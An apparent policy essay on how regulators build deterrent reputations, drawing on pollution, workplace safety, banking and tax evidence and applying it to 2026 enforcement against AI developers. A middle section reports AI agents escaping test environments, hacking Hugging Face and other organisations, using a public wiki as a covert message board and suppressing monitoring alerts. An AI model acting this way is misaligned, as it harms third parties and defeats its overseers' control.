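The result rests on only 24 fines, and their timing was not random. A state that fined a mill may have become stricter in other ways that year, and mills may have reacted to that as well. Mills also report their own pollution, so a mill that feared fines could have hidden its pollution instead of reducing it. Shimshack and Ward found no sign of this. Mills did not report more pollution when an inspector was present, even in the year after a fine. Only about 2% of mills broke their limits in an average month, so even a two-thirds reduction affected few mills at a time.

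Later work found smaller effects and one unwelcome effect. *Enforcement Spillovers* (Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack, 2018) examined 489 large paper, chemical, oil refining and steel plants, which together received 144 fines. The table, based on the working paper by Evans and colleagues, shows how other plants' pollution changed in the year after a fine.

| Other plants | Change in pollution |
|---|---|
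| Same state, same industry | 9% to 13% lower |
| Same state, different industry | 2% to 4% lower |
| Same industry, nearby but in another state | 3% to 4% higher |

Violations at plants in the same state and industry fell by 25% to 50%. Plants in other industries reacted much less, probably because managers learn more from what happens to companies like their own.

The increase across the state border has a different cause. When a fine makes one state's plants more cautious, they may produce less, and competitors in other states produce more in response. These competitors answer to a different regulator, so they have no new reason to fear a fine. Evans and colleagues estimate that this shift in production could cancel as much as 70% of the improvement within the state.

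The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Foreign rivals therefore answer to the same regulator for their European sales, which limits how much business strict enforcement shifts to them. But if the Commission makes developers more careful in Europe, a rival that launches first in other markets could still take customers there.

Shimshack and Alm (2019), in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, reviewed research on pollution, workplace safety and taxes. They concluded that traditional inspections and sanctions have important deterrent effects, but that deterrence cannot explain all of firms' behaviour. In a summary for the University of Virginia's Darden business school, Shimshack adds that informal actions such as phone calls and warning letters have limited effects. This gives reason to doubt that the European Commission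 can build a reputation for enforcing through its technical compliance dialogues. A private conversation may well correct one developer's fault, but it gives other developers little reason to expect a fine.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Some of the largest effects on other firms come from publicity. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. In 2009 OSHA began to issue press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Workplaces with penalties just above and just below the cutoff are likely to be similar, so Johnson could compare what inspectors later found at the neighbours of each group.

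After OSHA publicised a workplace's violations in a press release, similar workplaces within about five kilometres had 73% fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) reported reductions of about 36% within 10 kilometres and 30% within 50. Workers also had fewer injuries. Johnson, the economist who conducted the study, calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release.

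An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), gives reasons to doubt that OSHA's reputation explains the effect of its press releases. The publicised workplace had already been inspected and fined, so its managers learned nothing new about OSHA from the press release. Yet it seems to have improved more than workplaces that paid almost the same penalty without publicity, although the sample was small. Its neighbours did not concentrate their improvements on the kinds of violation described in the press release, as they might have if they were guessing at OSHA's priorities. And workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions. Johnson concludes that employers feared how their workers would respond to bad publicity. The press releases therefore had a strong general deterrent effect, but that effect is little evidence that firms thought OSHA was tougher.

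An AI regulator could use publicity in the same way if someone could act on it. Skilled AI researchers may have enough bargaining power, since they can leave for a competitor, and business customers can ask questions before they renew a contract. But consumers who use a chatbot for free may never hear that its developer missed a test.

### Few developers and few cases

A regulator's reputation should spread quickly among frontier developers because there are so few of them. In surveys of American industrial firms, as many as 90% of compliance officials knew of enforcement against other companies, according to Evans and colleagues.

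But in a small industry the regulator also faces the same companies repeatedly, so they can build reputations too. Kreps and Wilson analysed this in a second model, in which the challenger may be the type that persists even when it expects a fight. A challenger that backs down reveals that it can be deterred. Each side therefore keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first, even when both will almost certainly lose from fighting in the short run. An AI developer might spend $50 million contesting a $10 million fine to make officials hesitate before the next case.

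A reputation for enforcing cannot make up for a fine that is smaller than the gain from breaking the rule, as California's $1 million fine often would be. If the fine is only slightly larger than the gain, reputation works slowly. When the gain is 90% of the fine and ten occasions remain, developers comply only if they think the chance that the regulator is tough is above 35%. In the earlier example, that threshold was far below 1%.

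Deterrence depends more on the number of future cases than on the number of years they span. Kreps and Wilson show that if the two sides meet more often for smaller stakes, deterrence lasts until their dealings are almost over. An AI regulator that responds to every missed deadline and incomplete report has many chances to show that it will enforce. If it waits for a catastrophe, it may have only one chance, and the harm will already have happened.

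Officials also have less reason to build a reputation when cases are rare. Suppose an official discounts the future by 5% a year and has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. A case one year away then has a weight of 0.76, and a case three years away has a weight of 0.44. Both are well above the 0.15 needed to make punishing worthwhile when the official loses a net 7 points by doing it. But if the official loses 60, as might happen when the regulator withdraws a widely used model, the weight has to be at least 0.6. The official would order the withdrawal if similar cases came up every year, but not if they came up every three years.

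When officials leave, firms have to form a new opinion. Suppose that after one punishment, developers believe there is a 66% chance that the Attorney General is tough. An election then brings an even chance of a successor, and developers know only that 30% of candidates are tough. Their estimate falls to 48%. If the Attorney General's reputation had been ruined and the estimate were only 5%, the same election would raise it to about 18%. King and Lu (2021), in *The Rise, Fall and Stabilization of U.S. Inflation*, found that American inflation from 1969 to 2005 fits a similar model, in which some policymakers can commit to a plan, others cannot, and the public gradually learns which kind is in office. A good fit does not prove that people reasoned this way, but it suggests that officials' reputations do not pass fully to their successors.

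### Violations that others cannot see

It is clear from a paper mill's monthly figures whether it exceeded a numerical limit, but AI developers usually cannot tell whether a rival's test was adequate or why the regulator did not impose a penalty.

In the Bayesian example, suppose developers are sure that a rival skipped a test but think there was an even chance that the regulator had enough evidence to act. If nothing happens, their belief that the regulator is tough falls from 30% to 21%, rather than to 5%. This protects a tough regulator that had no case, but it also protects a soft regulator that had one, because it can quietly let the violation go and lose little of its reputation. A regulator that published its reasons for closing a case would give up this protection, so a tough regulator might want to publish them.

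A fine's effect on other firms also weakens with time. Fines in Shimshack and Ward's sample came on average more than five months after the violation, and much of their effect had faded by the second year. If a contested case against an AI developer takes years, other developers will already have made most of the decisions that a prompt fine could have influenced.

### Why small cases may not predict large ones

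The reputation models usually assume that each case has the same stakes, but an AI regulator may deal with a late incident report one month and an untested model used by millions of people the next. Late reports are easy to prove, and fining firms for them provokes little resistance, so a soft regulator may do it almost as readily as a tough one.

Developers can learn less about a regulator from ten easy cases than from one that a soft regulator would probably have dropped. Suppose tough regulators punish 95% of late reports and soft ones punish 85%. One fine for a late report then raises developers' belief that the regulator is tough from 30% to only 32%. Ten fines in a row raise it to 57%, still below the 66% reached after the single punishment in the earlier example.

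A regulator can also be tough on some violations and soft on others. The official in the earlier example, who expects a case every three years, would punish when that means losing 7 points and forgive when it means losing 60. This involves no pretence, because the official finds only the small cases worth bringing. A developer that understands these incentives would file every report on time but still launch the untested model.

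If a regulator has accepted a serious political conflict to punish one company, other companies can reasonably expect it to impose routine fines. The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 despite the risk of American tariffs, which was better evidence of its resolve than a fine on a company without powerful allies would have been. But Google could pay and keep its advertising business running, so an AI developer still cannot infer from that case that the Commission would take a popular model off the market.

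## What the first actions against AI developers tell other firms

Until the summer of 2026, a frontier developer had to judge AI regulators mainly by their cases against search engines and social networks. Between August and December, the European Commission, several US states and a federal agency took steps against AI developers. Most of these steps followed the same accident. A developer that had no part in that accident and is deciding how much to spend on securing its own tests should ask how hard each step was for the authority to take, and whether the authority would have acted if nothing had gone wrong.

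### AI agents that escaped from tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The test environment should have been sealed off, but City & State PA (2026) reports that the models got onto the internet and hacked the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had played the largest confirmed part.

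Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had also reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists two of the further cases involving OpenAI that emerged in September. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and researchers published details of a May attack on RubyGems, a site that distributes software to programmers.

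### From information requests to planned investigations

The Hugging Face hack happened just before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called this "an uncomfortable coincidence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The AI Act's duties already applied in July, but OpenAI could argue that a fine for its conduct that month would be a retroactive use of the Commission's powers. That argument would be weaker against a fine for anything OpenAI did after 2 August, such as reporting an incident late or failing to improve its test environment.

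The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, and Commission Executive Vice-President Virkkunen confirmed them on 29 August. These requests, which concerned safety, went to selected developers of the most advanced models. The Commission did not disclose which developers or how many. Press accounts often say that more than 30 companies received the requests, but Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) explains that this figure belongs to a separate set of questions about copyright.

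The Commission sent these questions mainly to companies that had no informal contact with the AI Office, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, according to Cornelißen. The office was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the two companies whose models had hacked others may not have received the first round of questions. Another developer could reasonably have concluded in early September that talking to the office informally delays formal questions.

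The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September. Asked about OpenAI's agents, Regnier said, "The AI Act is fully enforced", and added that the Commission could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents. But it had not yet fined anyone under these rules, and many older models had until August 2027 to comply, so "fully enforced" can only have meant that the powers were now available. The statement was a weak commitment because Regnier named no violation that would lead to a recall and no date for a decision, so nobody could later show that the Commission had broken its word.

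Constantin reports that by mid-October the AI Office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Among other things, it asked whether the companies' models run in environments the models cannot break out of. According to Uuk, the Commission asked for more in November, including how the two companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

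On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. None had opened by 6 December. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, as Stanciuc reports. The rules for proceedings that may end in a fine took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so missing procedures cannot explain the wait.

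Some politicians thought this was too slow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). But four months is quick compared with the Commission's four-year investigation of Google's advertising business, and officials who open a case before they understand what happened risk losing it.

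An investigation could also end without a fine. Before ordering a developer to act, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding. Like the informal talks, such a settlement would do little to deter other developers.

The Graz wiki incident gave the Commission a smaller and simpler case. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki, but Regnier would not say when it was filed. Cornelißen cites a report by The Next Web that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. If the incident was serious enough to report and the report was late, the Commission could prove the violation from the date OpenAI learned of the incident and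 the date it reported it, and other developers would understand why it was fined. If the report was on time, saying so would have shown other developers what counts as prompt.

### Whether the AI Act covers models under test

The largest legal obstacle for the Commission is the Act's exemption for research. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains how three definitions create this exemption. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU. On a literal reading, an unreleased model therefore triggers none of the duties to test, secure and report.

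Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, defends this reading. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that calling such an escape a release would be "a bit of a stretch" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

An anonymous Commission official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the hack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

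The comparison supports having a law against escapes, but it does not show that the AI Act is one. The three definitions depend on what a company uses a model for and whether it has released the model, and an accident changes neither. The Commission has better arguments. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, the exemption would not protect OpenAI's handling of that model, although the unreleased model played the larger part in the hack. Andrš argues that the Act may also cover models a company uses only internally, for instance to develop its next model. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

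It is also unclear how far the Act's reporting duties reach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the Hugging Face hack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Herbosch sits on the Commission's Scientific Panel, the expert group that advises the AI Office, so lawyers who defend companies are not the only ones with doubts about the Act's reach.

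No court has settled the question, so other developers have to guess. The dispute lowers their expected penalty because officials may hesitate to bring a case they could lose, and a developer they do fine has a strong argument on appeal. If the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, as the official conceded, it will not penalize a developer for a badly secured test environment unless a model gets out and does damage in the EU.

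### California's suit under older laws

California's frontier safety law, SB 53, was in force when the hack happened, but the state said the hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is plausible given how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if the risk endangers more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of property. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company's database may meet none of these conditions. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

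California acted despite the gap. Attorney General Bonta had announced a formal investigation of the hack by September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI announced the hack.

The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither written for AI. The first, California's unfair competition law, prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived customers and the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring that it did not provide. The second concerns public nuisances, which are activities that endanger or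 disturb a whole community. SB 53 does not appear on the title page, but it could still support the case because the unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

Unfair competition carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to match the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, 100,000 customers would bring the maximum to $250 million. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it operates and to give up any profits from the practices in question. For a company that earns billions, either order could matter more than the penalties.

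The complaint describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had left the test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details of all these incidents and of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

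These are one side's allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri also said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

The use of general law means that other developers can no longer assume conduct is safe because it falls below SB 53's thresholds. But nuisance law does not specify how secure a test environment has to be. A judgment might eventually clarify this. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. If a court accepted this, other developers would know that ignoring signs of an escape can make them liable. If the case settles, they may learn only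 the amount paid.

### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

Other states acted even though they have no frontier safety law. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition wrote in its letter that the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Later that month Alabama, a member of the coalition, issued its own subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

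The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for documents about safety incidents. Bot Mutiny summarises both steps from reports by CBS News, ABC News and Axios. The FTC's inquiry makes it less likely that the Trump administration will shield the industry from such questions, as developers might have expected given its opposition to state regulation of AI.

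| Authority | Law it relies on | Furthest step by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | AI Act | Formal information requests, with investigations reportedly planned |
| California | Unfair competition and public nuisance law | Lawsuit against OpenAI |
| Coalition of 15 states | Consumer protection and data privacy law | Letter to OpenAI, followed by Alabama's subpoena |
| FTC | Consumer protection law | Demands for documents from OpenAI and Anthropic |

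### How much to infer from an opened case

None of these steps has yet led to a final sanction over the hacks. No authority has fined a developer under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and no court has imposed a penalty under SB 53. Other developers therefore have evidence about the early stages of enforcement but almost none about how cases end.

Some early steps reveal more than others about how tough a regulator is. A request for information takes little effort and offends few people, so even a regulator that dislikes confrontation will send one. Suppose a tough Commission would send formal requests after 95% of widely reported hacks and a soft one after 80%. By Bayes' rule, a developer that put the chance of a tough Commission at 30% should raise its estimate only to 34% after a request. If a tough Commission would fine the company after 60% of such hacks and a soft one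 after 10%, a fine would raise the estimate from 30% to 72%.

California's lawsuit is stronger evidence than a request, because it commits a team of state lawyers to a long fight with one of the state's most prominent companies. The publicity makes up for some of that effort, since Bonta is an elected official. He announced the suit in a press release headed *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*. The suit is good evidence that he will take on a large developer when the public is alarmed, but weaker evidence that he will pursue a technical violation few voters would understand.

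Developers also have to work out why some companies face more trouble than others. Anthropic's model attacked three organisations, yet California's suit names only OpenAI. The state may have singled out OpenAI because of the scale of the Hugging Face attack, the number of incidents or the company's alleged refusal to cooperate. Other developers should answer subpoenas fully if cooperation made the difference, and spend more on containment if the scale of the attack did. Until an authority explains its choice, developers have a general reason to worry but little guidance on what to change.

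Other developers may learn to disclose less. OpenAI itself announced the Hugging Face attack and published a technical report. Bonta's complaint then used the company's disclosures against it, including its finding in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A developer's lawyers could conclude that publishing such findings is dangerous. The authorities would answer that OpenAI disclosed too little, since California complains of missing details and the AI Office found the voluntary documents insufficient. Both accounts fit what has happened so far. A court or regulator could reassure other developers by reducing a penalty when a company has disclosed fully and stating the size of the reduction. This is urgent because, according to Bot Mutiny, members of the Scientific Panel already fear that many incidents go unreported.

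### Lapses that cause no accident

Nearly everything California and the other states have done followed a publicised accident, but frontier safety laws are mainly meant to prevent accidents. A regulator that punishes a well-known hack may still ignore a skipped test that harms nobody. After an accident, victims complain, journalists ask questions and officials gain more from acting than from staying quiet, none of which happens after a harmless lapse.

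A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let a be the chance that a lapse leads to a publicised accident, q the chance of a penalty after such an accident, and r the chance of a penalty if no accident happens. The overall chance of a penalty is

p = a × q + (1 − a) × r

Suppose that 5% of lapses lead to an accident and that the fine is $600 million.

| Chance of penalty after an accident (q) | Chance of penalty without one (r) | Overall chance (p) | Expected penalty |
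|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 2.5% | $15 million |
| 90% | 0% | 4.5% | $27 million |
| 90% | 10% | 14% | $84 million |

Even if a developer concluded from the 2026 cases that q is 90% instead of 50%, its expected penalty would rise by only $12 million. A developer that could save $50 million by neglecting its test environment would still do so. Raising r from zero to 10% would change its decision.

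The objection is weaker for lapses that recur. If OpenAI lost control of its agents 80 times, and each escape independently had a 3% chance of becoming a public scandal, the chance of at least one scandal was about 91%. Even if the escapes were not independent, a developer that runs thousands of tests with poor containment will probably be caught eventually. Penalties after accidents can therefore deter careless testing reasonably well, but they work much less well against rare catastrophes. A developer might skip checking whether its models help with biological weapons for years without an accident, and the first accident could be the disaster that the law was supposed to prevent.

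There is some evidence about r, and it favours the Commission. Its safety requests in August covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release, which are all preventive measures. The Commission chose many of the recipients because it had not been talking to them, not because they had had an accident. Its copyright questions to more than 30 companies did not depend on an accident either. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing two of the most advanced models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

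California has less of a public record on preventive enforcement. The Attorney General has announced no action on the February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which concerned missing safeguards rather than reported harm. The federal export controls on Anthropic's models in June show that a government can act before an accident, but they did not enforce a published safety duty. The Commission's August requests are therefore the best available test of preventive enforcement. If a developer with a clean record gave poor answers about its safeguards and the Commission fined it, other developers would have their first good reason to expect a penalty for a lapse that harmed nobody.

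## What firms learn from delays, waivers and weakened rules

On 27 July 2026, a new EU law postponed another large part of the AI Act, six days before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. A developer judging the Commission's resolve had to decide how much this delay mattered. A concession is a delay, waiver or weakening of an obligation, granted before or after the obligation takes effect. Some concessions show that firms can pressure an authority into giving way, while others show only that it has found a mistake in its own rules.

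### Four acts that look alike

Four different actions can look like a retreat to an outsider. Lawmakers correct a rule when it does not do what they intended, for example when a computing-power threshold no longer identifies the most dangerous models. They postpone a rule when firms cannot yet follow it, perhaps because nobody has written the technical standards it relies on. They weaken a rule when firms could follow it but object to the cost. A regulator forgives a violation when it knows a firm broke the rule but takes no action.

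Firms learn more from a concession when a soft authority would grant it much more often than a tough one. In the earlier example, firms initially saw a 30% chance that the regulator was tough, and one forgiven violation cut this to 5%. The table repeats the calculation for the other acts, using invented probabilities.

| Concession | Chance that a tough authority grants it | Chance that a soft one grants it | Belief that the authority is tough afterwards |
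|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a mistaken rule | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Postponing a rule that lacks technical standards | 80% | 95% | 27% |
| Weakening a workable rule under pressure | 20% | 70% | 11% |
| Forgiving a known violation | 10% | 80% | 5% |

When standards are missing, almost any authority will delay, so firms learn very little from a delay. The chance that the authority is tough and delays is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, and the chance that it is soft and delays is 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. Firms' belief that it is tough therefore falls only from 30% to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.665), or 27%.

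Refusing the delay would have changed their belief much more, from 30% to 63%. But an authority that keeps the original date may have to punish firms for not doing something impossible, which would undermine its assurance that trying to comply protects them.

Firms may not know why an authority granted a delay. Suppose they think it equally likely that the standards were really missing and that lobbyists got their way, and that the probabilities in the table's second and third rows apply. Their belief then falls to 21%. An authority with a good reason for a delay can limit the damage to its reputation by publishing evidence that outsiders can check, such as a list of the unfinished standards.

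### Waiting and lobbying

Even a justified delay can make firms less likely to comply next time, because it rewards those that did not prepare. Suppose waiting saves a company $10 million if lawmakers move the deadline and costs it an extra $15 million in rushed work and penalties if they do not. The company waits if it puts the chance of a delay above 60%. If one successful plea for more time raises its estimate of that chance from 40% to 65%, it stops preparing, even if it still expects the regulator to punish every violation once the rule applies.

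Lobbying becomes more attractive for the same reason. If a year's delay is worth $50 million to a large developer and a campaign costs $2 million, the campaign is profitable if it raises the chance of a delay by more than 4 percentage points. A delay benefits the whole industry, so some firms will leave the campaigning to others. But when an industry has only a few large developers, each gains enough to pay for a campaign alone.

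These decisions can reinforce one another. If most firms wait, few will be ready at the deadline, and the regulator will have too many violators to punish. Lawmakers then have a stronger reason to grant another delay. A firm that prepared on time has spent money that its rivals saved, so it may wait next time.

### Bank rescues and later risk-taking

When American supervisors let insolvent savings institutions stay open in the 1980s, many of the institutions gambled. Their owners had little left to lose, so it is hard to tell how much of the gambling came from expecting leniency. Two later studies of banks tried to isolate the effect of expecting help.

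In *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, Dam and Koetter (2012) found that German banks were more likely to get into trouble when they had a higher expectation of rescue. An increase of two standard deviations, from a low to a high expectation, raised a bank's probability of distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. Simply comparing rescued banks with others would be misleading, because rescued banks are already in trouble. Dam and Koetter therefore estimated each bank's chance of rescue using regional political factors, which help explain why some banks were rescued but which they assumed do not affect how much risk banks take. The result depends on this assumption, which would fail if, say, local politicians also pressed banks to make risky loans.

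An earlier version, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2011), covers 3,517 banks between 1995 and 2006 and also compares how supervisors responded to the extra risks banks took because they expected a rescue. Warnings did not reduce this risk-taking. Measures aimed directly at a bank's managers, such as dismissal, did reduce it, and penalties had a weaker effect.

Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, studied the US government's rescue programme in the 2008 financial crisis. Using data on which banks applied for help, they compared banks that the government approved with similar banks that it turned down. In their working paper, Duchin and Sosyura (2012) report that approved banks' acceptance rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points relative to the banks turned down. The approved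 banks' risk of default rose by 21%, even though the capital ratios that supervisors watched had improved.

Some banks won approval but never took the money, and they increased their risks about as much as the banks that did. This suggests that banks reacted more to the sign of government protection than to the cash. But the government did not choose banks at random, and it may have approved those that were about to become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura partly corrected for this by matching banks on their financial condition and using the banks' links to politicians.

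Firms also seem to respond when a government withdraws its protection. Germany ended public guarantees for its savings banks in 2001 after a lawsuit. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014) used this as a natural experiment in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, and they conclude in the working paper version that the savings banks took less risk once the guarantees had gone. A government that has been lenient for decades can therefore still change how firms behave, at least if its new policy is hard to reverse.

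A delay in an AI law should affect a developer less than a rescue affects a bank, because the delay removes one duty for a limited time, while a rescue protects the bank's owners from many kinds of bad decision at once. Banks took more risk while their official ratios improved. A developer that expects leniency could likewise keep its required documents in order and cut back on safety work that the documents do not cover.

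### Repeated tax amnesties

A tax amnesty waives penalties for people and companies that pay overdue taxes within a set period. American states have offered well over 100 since the 1980s, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026), a research organisation. States often promise that an amnesty is the last chance to pay without a penalty, then offer another when they need money. Amnesties are therefore a good test of what firms learn from repeated forgiveness.

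*An Examination of Firms' Responses to Tax Forgiveness* (Shevlin, Thornock and Williams, 2016) compared publicly listed companies headquartered in states that offered a corporate income tax amnesty with similar companies elsewhere. In the sample, 39 states had offered at least one amnesty, and 30 of those had offered more than one. After a first amnesty, the state tax that companies in amnesty states paid as a percentage of profit fell by 0.64 percentage points relative to the other companies. The drop was 0.69 points after a second amnesty and 1.25 points after a third or later one.

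The measure is imprecise because it combines the taxes a company pays in every state where it operates, and because a company can legally lower its tax bill. States also tend to offer amnesties when their budgets are in trouble, and the same conditions may affect companies' taxes. Shevlin and colleagues tested several alternative explanations but could not rule out all of them.

They found the effect mainly in small companies. They attribute this to tax officials already watching large companies closely, so an amnesty does little to change a large company's view of its chances of being caught. Frontier developers resemble the large companies in this respect. If a regulator can follow each of them closely, a concession may affect their behaviour less than it would in an industry with thousands of firms.

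There is also direct evidence that taxpayers delay payment to take advantage of amnesties. Once a state has announced an amnesty, a company can hold back taxes due now, use the money as a free loan and pay during the amnesty. Some states prevent this by excluding recent debts from the amnesty. Ross and Buckwalter (2013), in *Strategic Tax Planning for State Tax Amnesties*, found that these states collected more tax in the months before an amnesty than states without the exclusion. They estimate that 4% to 6% of the money an average amnesty raises comes from payments taxpayers deliberately delayed. Using a second method, meant to correct for how states choose their rules, they estimate the share at 13% to 16.5%.

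Other studies found little or no harm. In *Tax Amnesties and Compliance in the Long Run*, Alm and Beck (1993) concluded from Colorado's 1985 amnesty that a typical amnesty was unlikely to damage voluntary compliance. *Tax Amnesties and Income Tax Compliance* found that Spain's 1991 amnesty had no effect on tax collection in the short or long term. Both studies looked at total revenue after a single amnesty, so they could have missed a reaction by a small group of companies, and they cannot show what happens after a third or fourth amnesty.

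An amnesty may even help if a government combines it with stricter enforcement. *Amazing Grace* (Alm, McKee and Beck, 1990) found in laboratory experiments that people complied more after an amnesty with tougher enforcement than after tougher enforcement alone. One possible reason is that the amnesty draws attention to the change. In the 1980s, American states paired amnesties with higher penalties and more money for enforcement, but The Pew Charitable Trusts reports that later amnesties were mostly a way to raise cash quickly.

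Braden Williams, who worked on the study of listed companies, says in McCombs School of Business' *Trump's New Tax Plan Seeks to Avoid Hidden Costs of Amnesty* that the tax authority loses credibility from an amnesty "as soon as it's repeated". The evidence mostly supports this, though the first amnesty in his own study also had a measurable effect.

Indiana's 2026 tax amnesty shows how a government can limit the reward for waiting. It covers only taxes from 2023 or earlier and excludes anyone who used the state's previous two amnesties. Lawmakers who postpone an AI rule could similarly give the extra time only to companies that had started preparing before they could have expected the delay.

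### France, Germany and the 3% limit

The EU once made a concession to its two largest economies over its deficit rules. Under the Stability and Growth Pact, a government's annual deficit should stay below 3% of the country's economic output. If it does not, EU finance ministers can open an excessive deficit procedure, which may end in a fine. France and Germany both exceeded the limit in 2002 and 2003. In November 2003 the Commission recommended moving to the next stage of the procedure against them, but the finance ministers refused.

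The same day, the European Central Bank warned in its *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions* that the ministers' decision "risks undermining the credibility of the institutional framework". The EU's Court of Justice annulled the decision in 2004, but the Commission then declared France and Germany "on track" to meet the rules, as European Business Review reported. A 2005 reform gave governments more time to reduce their deficits.

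If other governments had learned from the suspension that the rules would not be enforced, their deficits should have grown. The table shows five countries' deficits as a percentage of economic output, from Afflatet (2016), *Deficit Policy within the Framework of the Stability and Growth Pact*.

| Country | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Germany | 4.2 | 3.3 | Surplus of 0.2 |
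| Italy | 3.6 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Portugal | 3.7 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Greece | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.5 |

Afflatet found no statistically significant change in deficits after 2003 in the first twelve euro countries. Because economic growth also reduces deficits, the statistical model took account of growth, as well as unemployment and elections. The estimate did point towards larger deficits, and the data include the years of the financial crisis, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

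Afflatet's explanation is that the rules had little force from the start. This fits the reputation model, in which a concession changes beliefs only if it reveals something firms or governments did not already believe. If governments had put the chance of real enforcement at 5% before November 2003, the suspension could have lowered it by at most 5 percentage points. On this view, a concession does the most harm to an authority that people had taken seriously.

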